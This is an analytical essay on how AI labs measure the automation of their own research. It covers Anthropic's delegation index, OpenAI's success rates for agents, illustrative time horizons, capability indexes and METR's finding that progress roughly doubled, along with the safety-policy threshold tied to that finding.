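In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of the share of work its staff delegate to Claude. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. This figure matches the 26% success rate from November 2025 only by coincidence.

Anthropic calls the measure its R&D Automation Index and describes it as a prototype. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

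Anthropic examined internal records, including Slack messages, to estimate how much work falls at each level. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, so at least 64% was at AL3. Anthropic found no area of its research and development at AL5.

The index measures how much teams delegate to Claude, not whether the work succeeds. A team might let Claude lead a project that later fails, or keep control of one that Claude could have handled. Delegation is still indirect evidence of success, because people usually stop delegating work that Claude keeps getting wrong. But delegation can also rise because managers encourage it, running agents becomes cheaper, or a new tool makes it easier to assign them work.

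The boundaries between levels can also make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose Claude did 45% of every task in February and 55% in August. The share of tasks in which it did most of the work would jump from zero to 100%, although its contribution grew by only ten percentage points. So the rise from under 1% to 26% doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as capable in six months.

Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. That claim goes further than the index, which measures who leads the work, not how quickly it gets done. Claude could lead a quarter of the projects while the company waited just as long as before for computing time or for people to review the results. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that such measurements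 have no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

As engineers let Claude lead more of their work, they will eventually hand over problems they used to consider too hard or too important to delegate. The success rate on open-ended sessions could then level off or fall even while Claude is improving.

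## OpenAI's success rates on tasks set by its researchers

OpenAI, like Anthropic, measures how often AI agents succeed at tasks its own staff give them. It sorts the tasks by how long they would take a person, rather than by how open-ended they are. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that agents had completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Because the tasks are sorted by human time, readers can also use these rates to estimate a rough time horizon and compare it with METR's.

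### How OpenAI computes the rates

OpenAI described its method in an earlier report, in September 2026. An AI agent acting as the classifier reads researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimates how long a person would have needed for each task, and looks for a known outcome. If a researcher asked a coding agent to fix a crashing program, the known outcome might be a later run in which the program worked.

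"Researcher" here means anyone in OpenAI's research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Much of the work they delegate to agents is programming and troubleshooting. Very little of the text agents produced was high-level planning.

The September charts ran from January to July. The November figures start in March, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI used an updated method for them. A July rate from the September report is therefore not comparable with an October rate from the November report. Within the November report, the March and October rates are comparable if OpenAI applied the new method to both.

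Nobody timed people doing these tasks, so the classifier can put a task in the wrong group. If it often confuses three-hour tasks with six-hour ones, the two groups' success rates will look too similar. This has little effect on the headline numbers but a large effect on a time horizon, which depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

### What the exclusions could hide

In September, OpenAI left out every session whose outcome was unclear. Suppose the classifier finds a clear outcome for 50 of 100 sessions, and 23 of those succeeded. The published rate is 46%. If all the unclear sessions failed, the true rate is 23%, and if they all succeeded, it is 73%.

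The exclusion could bias the success rate in either direction. Researchers may leave no record of a failure when they give up on an agent and do the job alone, or of a success when they take a good answer and close the session. The exclusion probably favours work that is easy to check, since a program either runs or crashes, but an experiment's design can look reasonable for months before anyone knows whether it was a good idea. That would reduce the advantage of measuring real use over fixed task sets, which also favour checkable work.

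The exclusion could produce a rise from March to October only if it worked differently in the two months. This is possible, because agents may have been testing their own work more often by October. Some successes that would have counted as uncertain in March would then have counted as successes in October.

OpenAI's September chart also omitted any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 different users. This rule prevents a few heavy users from determining the success rate shown. The omitted points were probably mostly for long tasks in the early months, when fewer people were delegating them, so the chart may leave out some of the lowest rates.

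With 50 sessions, a success rate of 23% would have a margin of error of about 12 points. If each month had only 50 sessions, the margin on the difference between March and October would be about 18 points for the shorter tasks and 16 for the longer ones. The success rates rose by 23 and 22 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the rises, even if similar sessions by the same person widen the margins somewhat.

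### Success with and without help

The September report included successes in which a researcher had intervened. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. The November rates count only successes without help, so they can rise if agents need less help, even if they finish no more tasks than before.

Suppose agents completed 40% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, with or without help, in both March and October. The unassisted rate would still rise from 13% to 35% if the share of successes that needed help fell from about two thirds to one eighth. This would be an improvement for the researchers, who would get the same results with much less supervision, but it would not mean that agents could do tasks that had been beyond them.

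Researchers also have less attention to give each agent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that in October, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

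A researcher running 16 agents cannot steer each of them closely. Some agents will succeed alone on tasks where the researcher would once have made an unnecessary correction, which raises the unassisted success rate. Others will fail because nobody noticed they had gone wrong. These failures lower the overall success rate but not the unassisted rate, because a rescued task would not have counted as an unassisted success. The published unassisted rate could therefore rise because researchers are busier, even if the model has not changed.

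As at Anthropic, less supervision may also inflate the success rate by letting more mistakes go unnoticed. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

### Differences between kinds of work

The averages combine kinds of work on which agents perform very differently. OpenAI estimated the unassisted success rates below for August 1 to October 18.

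| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code is the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. Agents' success rates on this work and on monitoring differed by 2.4 in log-odds, more than twice the gain on two-to-four-hour tasks from March to October.

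Part of the gap may come from task length, if monitoring requests tend to be short and serving code takes longer. Part may come from what counts as success. Many training runs go smoothly for hours, and an agent monitoring one succeeds by correctly reporting no problem. Launching a run, by contrast, requires a working configuration, and serving code has to fit into a large system that other people are changing. Success rates also don't show how serious each failure is, and one serious fault missed by a monitoring agent could far outweigh what it saved on the quiet runs.

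Success rates vary less across OpenAI's broader categories because each category averages easier and harder tasks. TechRadar reports that agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure.

This unevenness makes the averages a limited guide to research as a whole, because the slow parts of a project hold up the rest. OpenAI similarly said in September that as automation advances, the tasks hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

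### Changes in what researchers delegate

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise in success rates doesn't measure ability alone. Its September report contains evidence that they did. In January, most of the agents' output was research and infrastructure code. By August, every kind of work had grown, notably technical help and run monitoring, the two kinds agents do best on.

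A shift between kinds of work could explain a noticeable part of the 23-point rise on two-to-four-hour tasks, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Suppose agents succeed at 75% of monitoring and technical questions and 43% of everything else. If monitoring and technical questions grew from 10% to 30% of tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 46.2% to 52.6%, or about six points. Their share would have to grow by more than 70 percentage points to produce the whole rise.

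Researchers could also have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate within each kind of work, which a breakdown by category would not show. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) lists better delegation choices, alongside stronger models, as a possible cause of the rise.

The opposite effect is also possible, because better agents give researchers reason to delegate harder tasks. OpenAI found in September that its researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks. Suppose a task takes three hours and a failed attempt saves no time. If the agent has a 23% chance of success, delegating saves 0.69 hours on average, so it is worthwhile only if writing the request and checking the result take less than 41 minutes. With a 46% chance, the limit is 83 minutes. Tasks that were not worth delegating in March may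 therefore be worth delegating in October, and they are probably harder than the average task agents already had.

The same arithmetic helps explain why researchers value agents that fail more often than they succeed. In an internal poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The agents are expensive, though. The median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, at list prices.

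The increase in use makes it harder to know which effect is larger. Agent activity was 11 times as high in October as in May, so much of October's work may have been of a kind that nobody gave to agents in the spring. Running the newer agents on a sample of the old requests would settle the question, as it would for Anthropic's sessions.

### An illustrative time horizon

The four headline rates are enough to draw a curve like METR's for each month. The following illustration is not a figure that OpenAI published.

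The geometric midpoint of two to four hours is √(2 × 4), or about 2.8 hours, and that of four to eight hours is about 5.7 hours. The second midpoint is twice the first, so the drop in log-odds between the two groups is the slope per doubling of task length.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds at 2.8 hours | −1.21 (23%) | −0.16 (46%) |
| Log-odds at 5.7 hours | −1.90 (13%) | −0.62 (35%) |
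| Fall per doubling of task length | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Halvings needed to get from 2.8 hours to a 50% success rate | 1.74 | 0.35 |
| 50% time horizon | 0.84 hours (51 minutes) | 2.2 hours (2 hours 13 minutes) |

The horizon grows by a factor of 2.6, or 1.4 doublings, in seven months. That is one doubling about every five months, close to the 131 days METR estimated for models released since 2023. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the calculation rests on several assumptions:

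- **The midpoints represent the tasks in each group.** If tasks in the longer group typically took five hours instead of 5.7, the doubling time would be 6.1 months.
- **The log-odds fall in a straight line.** This matters most for March, when the 50% point was far below two hours, the shortest task in either group.
- **A person could have completed every task.** If one task in ten was impossible, perhaps because the request made no sense or a tool was broken, the horizons for the possible tasks would be about one hour and three hours, and the doubling time 4.4 months.
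- **The classifier's time estimates are equally accurate in both months.** If they were always twice too long, both horizons would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. A standard that drifted would change it.
- **The tasks within each group, and the sessions left out, are alike in both months.** OpenAI's own warning gives reason to doubt this.

Small errors in the March rates can have a large effect. A five-point error is easy to get by chance, since a 23% success rate measured over about 270 sessions has a margin of error of five points. The table below varies the March rates and keeps October's fixed.

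| March rate, 2–4 hours | March rate, 4–8 hours | March horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% (reported) | 13% (reported) | 51 minutes | 5.0 months |
| 28% | 18% | 54 minutes | 5.4 months |
| 18% | 8% | 55 minutes | 5.4 months |
| 28% | 13% | 1 hour 26 minutes | 11 months |
| 18% | 13% | 11 minutes | 1.9 months |
| 23% | 8% | 1 hour 26 minutes | 11 months |
| 23% | 18% | 11 minutes | 2.0 months |
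| 28% | 8% | 1 hour 50 minutes | 25 months |
| 18% | 18% | None | None |

If both March rates are wrong by five points in the same direction, the doubling time barely changes. If only one is wrong by that much, the doubling time can be anywhere from two to 11 months. If they are wrong in opposite directions, the doubling time is either 25 months or impossible to calculate, because a model that does equally well at both task lengths has a flat line that never reaches 50%. Rounding alone can move the doubling time between 4.3 and 5.9 months, since a reported 23% could be anything from 22.5% to 23.5%, and both March rates have the same half-point uncertainty.

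The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of curve. If the slope was the same in both months and the apparent change was noise, the best fit gives a doubling time of about three and a half months. If the slopes differed, the doubling time depends on the success rate. The 80% horizon grows only from 13 minutes to 16, a rate of one doubling every 19 months.

That last result resembles Naam's estimate of about 16 minutes for OpenAI at 80% success. Naam also found that this horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend suggest. But the 80% figures here come from extending a line from tasks of two hours or more down to shorter ones, so they are poor independent support. Success rates on tasks of 10 to 30 minutes would be much better evidence.

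METR (2026) had far more data, but a March correction to its fitting procedure still lowered recent models' estimated 50% horizons by up to 20%. The two-point calculation has no extra data that could reveal a similar mistake.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Extended to a 24-hour task, or three working days, the October curve predicts success without help about 17% of the time. This doesn't contradict the announcement, which covers only well-defined tasks done under direction, but it suggests that an agent left alone with several days' work would usually fail.

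### Why METR's horizons are longer

METR's latest time horizons range from at least 16 hours to about a working week. The illustrative horizon for OpenAI's agents in October is 2.2 hours, which is between a seventh and an eighteenth as long.

Much of the gap could arise because the two organisations estimate times for different people. METR times people who are new to the task, and on its own code such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier estimates times for a researcher who knows the project, multiplying 2.2 hours by those ratios gives 11 to 40 hours for a newcomer, about the range of METR's recent results. The match is only suggestive, since the ratios come from one organisation's code and the classifier's estimates may be for a less experienced person.

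The tasks differ too, since METR's are self-contained and clearly specified. Lee points out that in real workplaces, tasks are often connected to other tasks, what needs doing may be unclear, and goals can change along the way. A researcher's request may depend on a conversation the agent had no access to. Some of the failures on OpenAI's tasks were presumably caused by the request or the tools rather than the model.

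OpenAI's rule for success is also stricter in practice. Nobody intervenes in METR's tests, so an agent that starts badly can recover and still pass. An OpenAI researcher who sees a bad start may step in, and the task then no longer counts as an unassisted success, even if the agent would have recovered alone. METR also chooses suitable software for each model, while OpenAI's staff use whatever model and tools suit them that day. EconoTimes reports that shifts to more expensive models may have contributed to the staff's increased spending, so their sessions probably include some weaker models.

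One difference should work in the opposite direction, because OpenAI's researchers, like the users of Anthropic's chat service, can avoid giving an agent tasks they expect it to fail. The horizon for all their work, including the tasks they do themselves, is therefore probably shorter than 2.2 hours when time is measured the same way.

For the same reason, OpenAI's 46% cannot be compared with Anthropic's 26%, which is the share of all research and development work, weighted by human working time, that Claude leads. An agent could succeed at nearly half of the tasks that researchers hand over and still do only a small part of the company's research.

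## Anthropic's capability index and the finding of doubled speed

Models soon saturate any fixed set of tasks, so some organisations also use a capability index, which estimates a single score for each model from many benchmarks. They can then replace old benchmarks with new ones without ending the series of scores. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. In November 2026, METR used the AECI to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025.

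### How an index outlives its benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the model behind the ECI. It resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each AI model m has an ability, C. Each benchmark b has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

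which in log-odds is a straight line:

log-odds(score) = α × (C − D)

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep if the tasks are about equally hard, because a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. METR's time-horizon curve has the same shape, but METR bases each task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, while Ho and colleagues estimate difficulty from the scores alone.

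They can do this because many models have scores on more than one benchmark. Suppose a lab has an old test with difficulty 0 and slope 1, and adds a harder test whose difficulty and slope are still unknown.

| | Old test | New test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | Not run | 0 |
| Model B | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| Model C | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Model D | Not run | 73% | 4 |

The old test gives the first three models' abilities as 0, 1 and 2, the log-odds of their scores of 50%, 73% and 88%. Models B and C took both tests. From B to C, ability rises by 1 and the log-odds on the new test also rise by 1, from −2 to −1, so the new test's slope is 1. Model C would need one more unit of ability to score 50% on the new test, so the test's difficulty is 3. Model D scored 73%, which puts its ability one unit above that difficulty, at 4.

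The lab can now compare A with D, although they have no test in common. The old test could not have measured D's lead accurately, because D would have scored about 98% on it. If 5% of the questions were broken, the log-odds gap between C and D would have looked half as large.

The ability estimates depend on the models that took both tests. If luck had raised model C's score on the new test from 27% to 32%, the new test would have seemed steeper and easier, and D's ability would have been estimated at 3.4. That five-point error would have cut D's lead over C by 30%.

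Real indexes have more links than this. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings, and excluded any model scored on three or fewer benchmarks. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope would predict the same scores, so they fixed the scale by setting one benchmark, WinoGrande, to difficulty 0 and slope 1. Epoch AI's public index uses the same method but numbers the scale differently.

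The resulting abilities predict METR's time horizons reasonably well, accounting for 85% of the variation in their logarithm. But a single number can't show which kinds of task a model is good at. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues also think their method overestimates how hard the newest benchmarks are, because few models do well on them at first.

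### Anthropic's version and the ratio of slopes

The guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes Anthropic's version of the index (AECI), which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic combines these results with Epoch's public data. Few results connect the two sets, so an AECI score can't be compared directly with a public ECI score.

Using internal benchmarks lets Anthropic include unreleased models, but it also prevents anyone outside the company from rerunning the calculation with a suspicious benchmark removed.

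To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a chosen date and one after it. If the first line rises b₁ points a year and the second b₂, then

slope ratio = b₂ / b₁

A ratio of 1 means the score is rising as fast as before, and a ratio of 2 means it is rising twice as fast. Multiplying every score by the same number, or adding the same number to all of them, leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio can therefore be compared across indexes even when the scores can't, as long as the scales differ only in these ways.

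The best score on Epoch AI's public index has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic put its earlier trend at 13.6 AECI points a year, based on a line through eight models ending with Claude Opus 4.6. The two rates are similar but not directly comparable, because Epoch's is based on the best released model from any company, while Anthropic's is based only on its own models and uses a different set of tests.

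### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. From August 12 to October 29, its staff had worked with Anthropic's data. METR's list of what they could see, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), headcount, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it thought too sensitive.

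METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic's own estimate in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. These models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

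Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, draws attention to how much the result depends on the method.

| Estimate | Change in pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5× |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7× |
| METR, with Anthropic's unreleased models | 1.9× (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other companies' models added | 1.4× |
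| METR, across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2× (1.3× or 3× would not surprise it) |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty within one analysis. Other defensible analytic choices give anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR's overall judgment also draws on evidence that it could not publish. Most of the project's staff came to believe in a rough doubling, but some disagreement remained.

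METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks because the AECI, like most benchmarks, consists mainly of work that is easy to check. This bias could make the AECI overstate progress, but METR also saw signs that the index had sometimes understated growth in what models could do in practice.

The ratio of 1.9 may also be too high because its baseline is 2023 to 2025, and METR notes that there are reasons to think Anthropic's progress was unusually slow in those years. If the company's normal pace was 25% faster than that, the ratio would fall to about 1.5.

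### Whether Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off jump

Much of the early argument about acceleration concerned one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic measured it at 5.8 AECI points above the trend line through the company's earlier models, or about five months of progress at the old pace. The later Claude Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the same line. In the spring, a reader could reasonably have concluded from these two results that Mythos was unusual and that nothing else had changed.

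In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers whether Anthropic just used more computing power to train Mythos, which belongs to a new and larger class of models than Opus. If its size explains the jump, later models should improve from that higher level at the old speed.

This explanation makes a prediction that the later data can test. Take the old pace of 13.6 points a year and add a single jump of 5.8 points halfway through the first year. The average pace since the start of that year would then look like this:

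| Time since October 2025 | Points gained with a single jump | Points gained at the old pace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12.6 | 6.8 | 1.85 |
| 12 months | 19.4 | 13.6 | 1.43 |
| 24 months | 33.0 | 27.2 | 1.21 |

A single jump in capability would make progress look nearly twice as fast at first, but the ratio would then fall, to about 1.4 by October 2026. Instead, adding the newest models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. The jump accounts for a little under half of the extra progress that a ratio of 1.9 implies.

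dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reached a similar result by redrawing METR's chart. With a jump at Mythos allowed, the later slope was still 1.63 times the earlier one. It was 1.69 times when dprkay delayed the change of slope by ten weeks, to give researchers time to make use of the new model. These are informal fits to a handful of points with wide error bars, made with the help of Claude Opus 5.5, and dprkay accepts that the whole pattern might be noise.

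METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. dprkay points out that this statement clearly rules out compute growing faster year after year, but perhaps not a single model receiving an unusually large share. The ambiguity hardly matters, because the arithmetic above shows that such a model could explain only part of the rise.

Anthropic's models may also have become better at Anthropic's tests in particular. Engineers who see the same internal benchmarks every week will tend to fix the weaknesses those benchmarks reveal, even if nobody trains on the tasks. This could inflate the AECI without affecting the public index. But *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of comments on the forum LessWrong, reports that the change in Anthropic's trend also appears in the public index. Claude Fable 5.2's lead on Epoch AI's hand-graded tasks is also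 evidence against the idea that Claude's scores come mainly from practice on benchmarks.

So the acceleration probably outlasted Mythos. That leaves the question of its cause.

### A late arrival of an older speed-up

Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best score on the public index had already sped up once, by about 90% in April 2024, around the time companies began to concentrate on reasoning models. These models are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. METR's time horizons accelerated by about 40% in October 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared how well straight lines and accelerating curves predicted results left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, on three of four measures.

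nostalgebraist argues that this was really a change at OpenAI, whose models dominated the top of the index at the time. Anthropic's trend showed nothing similar in 2024. It bent only in late 2025, by about the same factor of two. On this reading, the industry has not sped up twice. Each company sped up once, when it learned to do reinforcement learning on a large scale, and Anthropic got there later. Nobody credited coding agents with the change in 2024, because the agents of that time were not good enough.

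This is a serious alternative. It would explain why METR's ratio drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are added, since those companies sped up earlier, which makes the first line steeper. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but according to Lorica, it tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which by itself would make the pace roughly 1.7 times the old one.

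A new training method should raise the slope once, whereas help from AI should keep raising it as the AI gets better. METR reports signs that some growth rates have increased further in recent months, and dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently. Both favour AI assistance, but one year of scores with large error bars is not enough to decide between the two explanations. OpenAI's trend would be a useful second case because its researchers also rely heavily on agents. If agents are the cause, OpenAI should show a second break of its own.

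Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because the reasons for it are among the passages that Anthropic had removed. Some of Anthropic's researchers seem to doubt it. dprkay notes that two of the 11 researchers METR quotes named hiring as the biggest factor or one of the biggest, and that another preferred an explanation unrelated to AI. That explanation is redacted in the public version.

### How much AI would have to help each researcher

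Anthropic has said that doubling the pace of progress would take far more than doubling each researcher's productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much more. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Models improve partly because companies train them with more compute and partly because researchers find ways to get more out of the same compute. Suppose each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four and compute still contributes one, research must contribute three, or three times as much as before. If research had been contributing twice as much as compute, it would have to contribute 2.5 times as much as before.

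Researchers also need compute to run experiments. Cotra uses a simple model from economics in which the rate of discovery depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour without extra compute for experiments. Cotra's range is four to nine times. Since faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra suggests the boost needed today may be around tenfold.

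In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company.

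Running the same model in the other direction shows how much the estimated speedup depends on the surveys. With compute and research contributing equally at the start, a 12-fold boost to labour makes discovery about 3.5 times as fast and overall progress about 2.2 times as fast. If staff overestimate the boost threefold, so that it is really fourfold, discovery doubles and overall progress is 1.5 times as fast. Both results fall inside METR's range. The surveys are therefore compatible with AI having doubled the pace, as METR says, but they would be equally compatible with a much smaller effect.

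METR was also told that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and makes few fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that this would soon change. It found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more details.

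### Whether "twice as fast" has a meaning

Gregory Lewis raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, which is that capabilities have no good y-axis. Speed can only be said to double if it is measured in equal units. A car that covers 50 kilometres in the first hour and 100 in the second has doubled its speed because every kilometre is the same length. Lewis compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The spacing of the scale depends on the assumptions of the statistical model.

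Multiplying or shifting all the scores leaves the slope ratio unchanged, but stretching one part of the scale more than another changes it. If a point above Anthropic's October 2025 level represented only 53% as much ability as a point below it, a ratio of 1.9 would mean no acceleration. The benchmark results can't rule this out. Ho and colleagues assumed their S-shaped curve because it is simple and roughly matches how scores rise in practice, and a different curve would space the same models differently.

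Agreement with other measures is weaker support for the finding than it may seem. Lewis points out that people design benchmarks in response to the models of the day, so the 2024 bend in both the ECI and METR's time horizons could be a shared artefact. dprkay worries that the same practice may tend to produce straight lines on an index regardless of how the models change.

One reply is to compare companies instead of periods. If one company takes six months to get from a score of 150 to 160 and another takes a year, the first was faster over that range, however much ability each point represents, because both crossed the same part of the scale. This doesn't work for METR's finding, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past, when its models were on a lower part of the scale.

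The best reply is to translate the index into a quantity that people care about directly. Ho and colleagues found that each unit of ability multiplies METR's time horizon by about 40. At the pace they measured for the best models, 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows 7.6-fold a year. At twice that pace, it would grow 58-fold. A company or a government would prepare differently for these two growth rates, whether or not task length is the true measure of intelligence.

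This version of the claim can be checked against METR's revised suite, on which Claude's time horizon doubled every 3.7 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November. From there to Mythos Preview in April 2026, it doubled every 2.8 months, about 1.3 times as fast. But METR's interval for Mythos is so wide that the later pace could have been anywhere from about half the earlier one to nearly three times it. Time horizon has a more meaningful unit than the index, so it could in principle answer Lewis's objection, but its estimates for the most capable models are too imprecise to confirm what the index shows.

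### A safety threshold at a factor of two

The exact size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic wrote a doubling into its safety policy. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, the threshold for AI-accelerated progress is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if it is plausible that the cause is AI automating the work rather than more compute or other inputs.

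The policy's first condition is stricter than METR's ratio in one respect, because it compares the current pace with the fastest sustained stretch, while METR uses the average of an earlier period. If that stretch was 20% faster than the average, a ratio of 1.9 on METR's measure would be about 1.6 on the policy's.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

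Both versions are consistent with a figure just under two, but a reader of the public version could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic intends as an early warning.

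In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on November 5, and the next day Cotra argued from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

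A policy has good reason to count expectations, because a slope fitted to past scores reacts slowly. If a company's pace doubled overnight, its average pace over the previous 12 months would be only 1.25 times the old one after three months and 1.5 times after six. A company that waited for the average to reach twice the old pace would work at double speed for a year before its rule took effect. Counting expectations also makes the dispute over 1.7 or 1.9 less important, since neither figure has to reach two.

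The drawback is that an expectation is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, accepted this criticism in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying.

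That reasoning is stronger for the causes of the speed-up than for its size. A list of the training methods that worked would help a competitor, but it is harder to see how a competitor would benefit from the AECI scores with half the benchmarks left out, or from a slope ratio computed only on tests that have not changed since 2024. Those results would let readers see whether the doubling depends on a few new tests. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed in the following weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

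## Forecasts made from these trends and how they fared

Forecasters have been extending these trends since early 2025, long enough to check some of their predictions. METR's time horizon has the longest record.

### Predictions of the time horizon

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated from a trend in which the time horizon doubled every seven months. They wrote that if the results carried over to real software work, AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a horizon of about an hour, so the trend implied four hours by April 2026. METR measured at least 16 hours for that month's Claude Mythos Preview, and the bottom of its interval, 8.5 hours, was more than twice the prediction. Going from one hour to 16 in 14 months is one doubling every three and a half months.

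The original trend reaches month-long tasks (about 167 working hours) in mid-2029. At the faster rate, doubling every 131 days from 16 hours in April 2026, the horizon reaches that length in mid-2027.

Thomas Kwa and colleagues had warned that progress since 2024 might be faster than their trend line. In April 2025, Kwa guessed that horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks that labs can train on, and every seven months on more realistic work. His guess for well-defined tasks was about right, but his guess for more realistic work is hard to judge, because the rough calculation from OpenAI's success rates gives a doubling time of five months at 50% success and 19 months at 80%.

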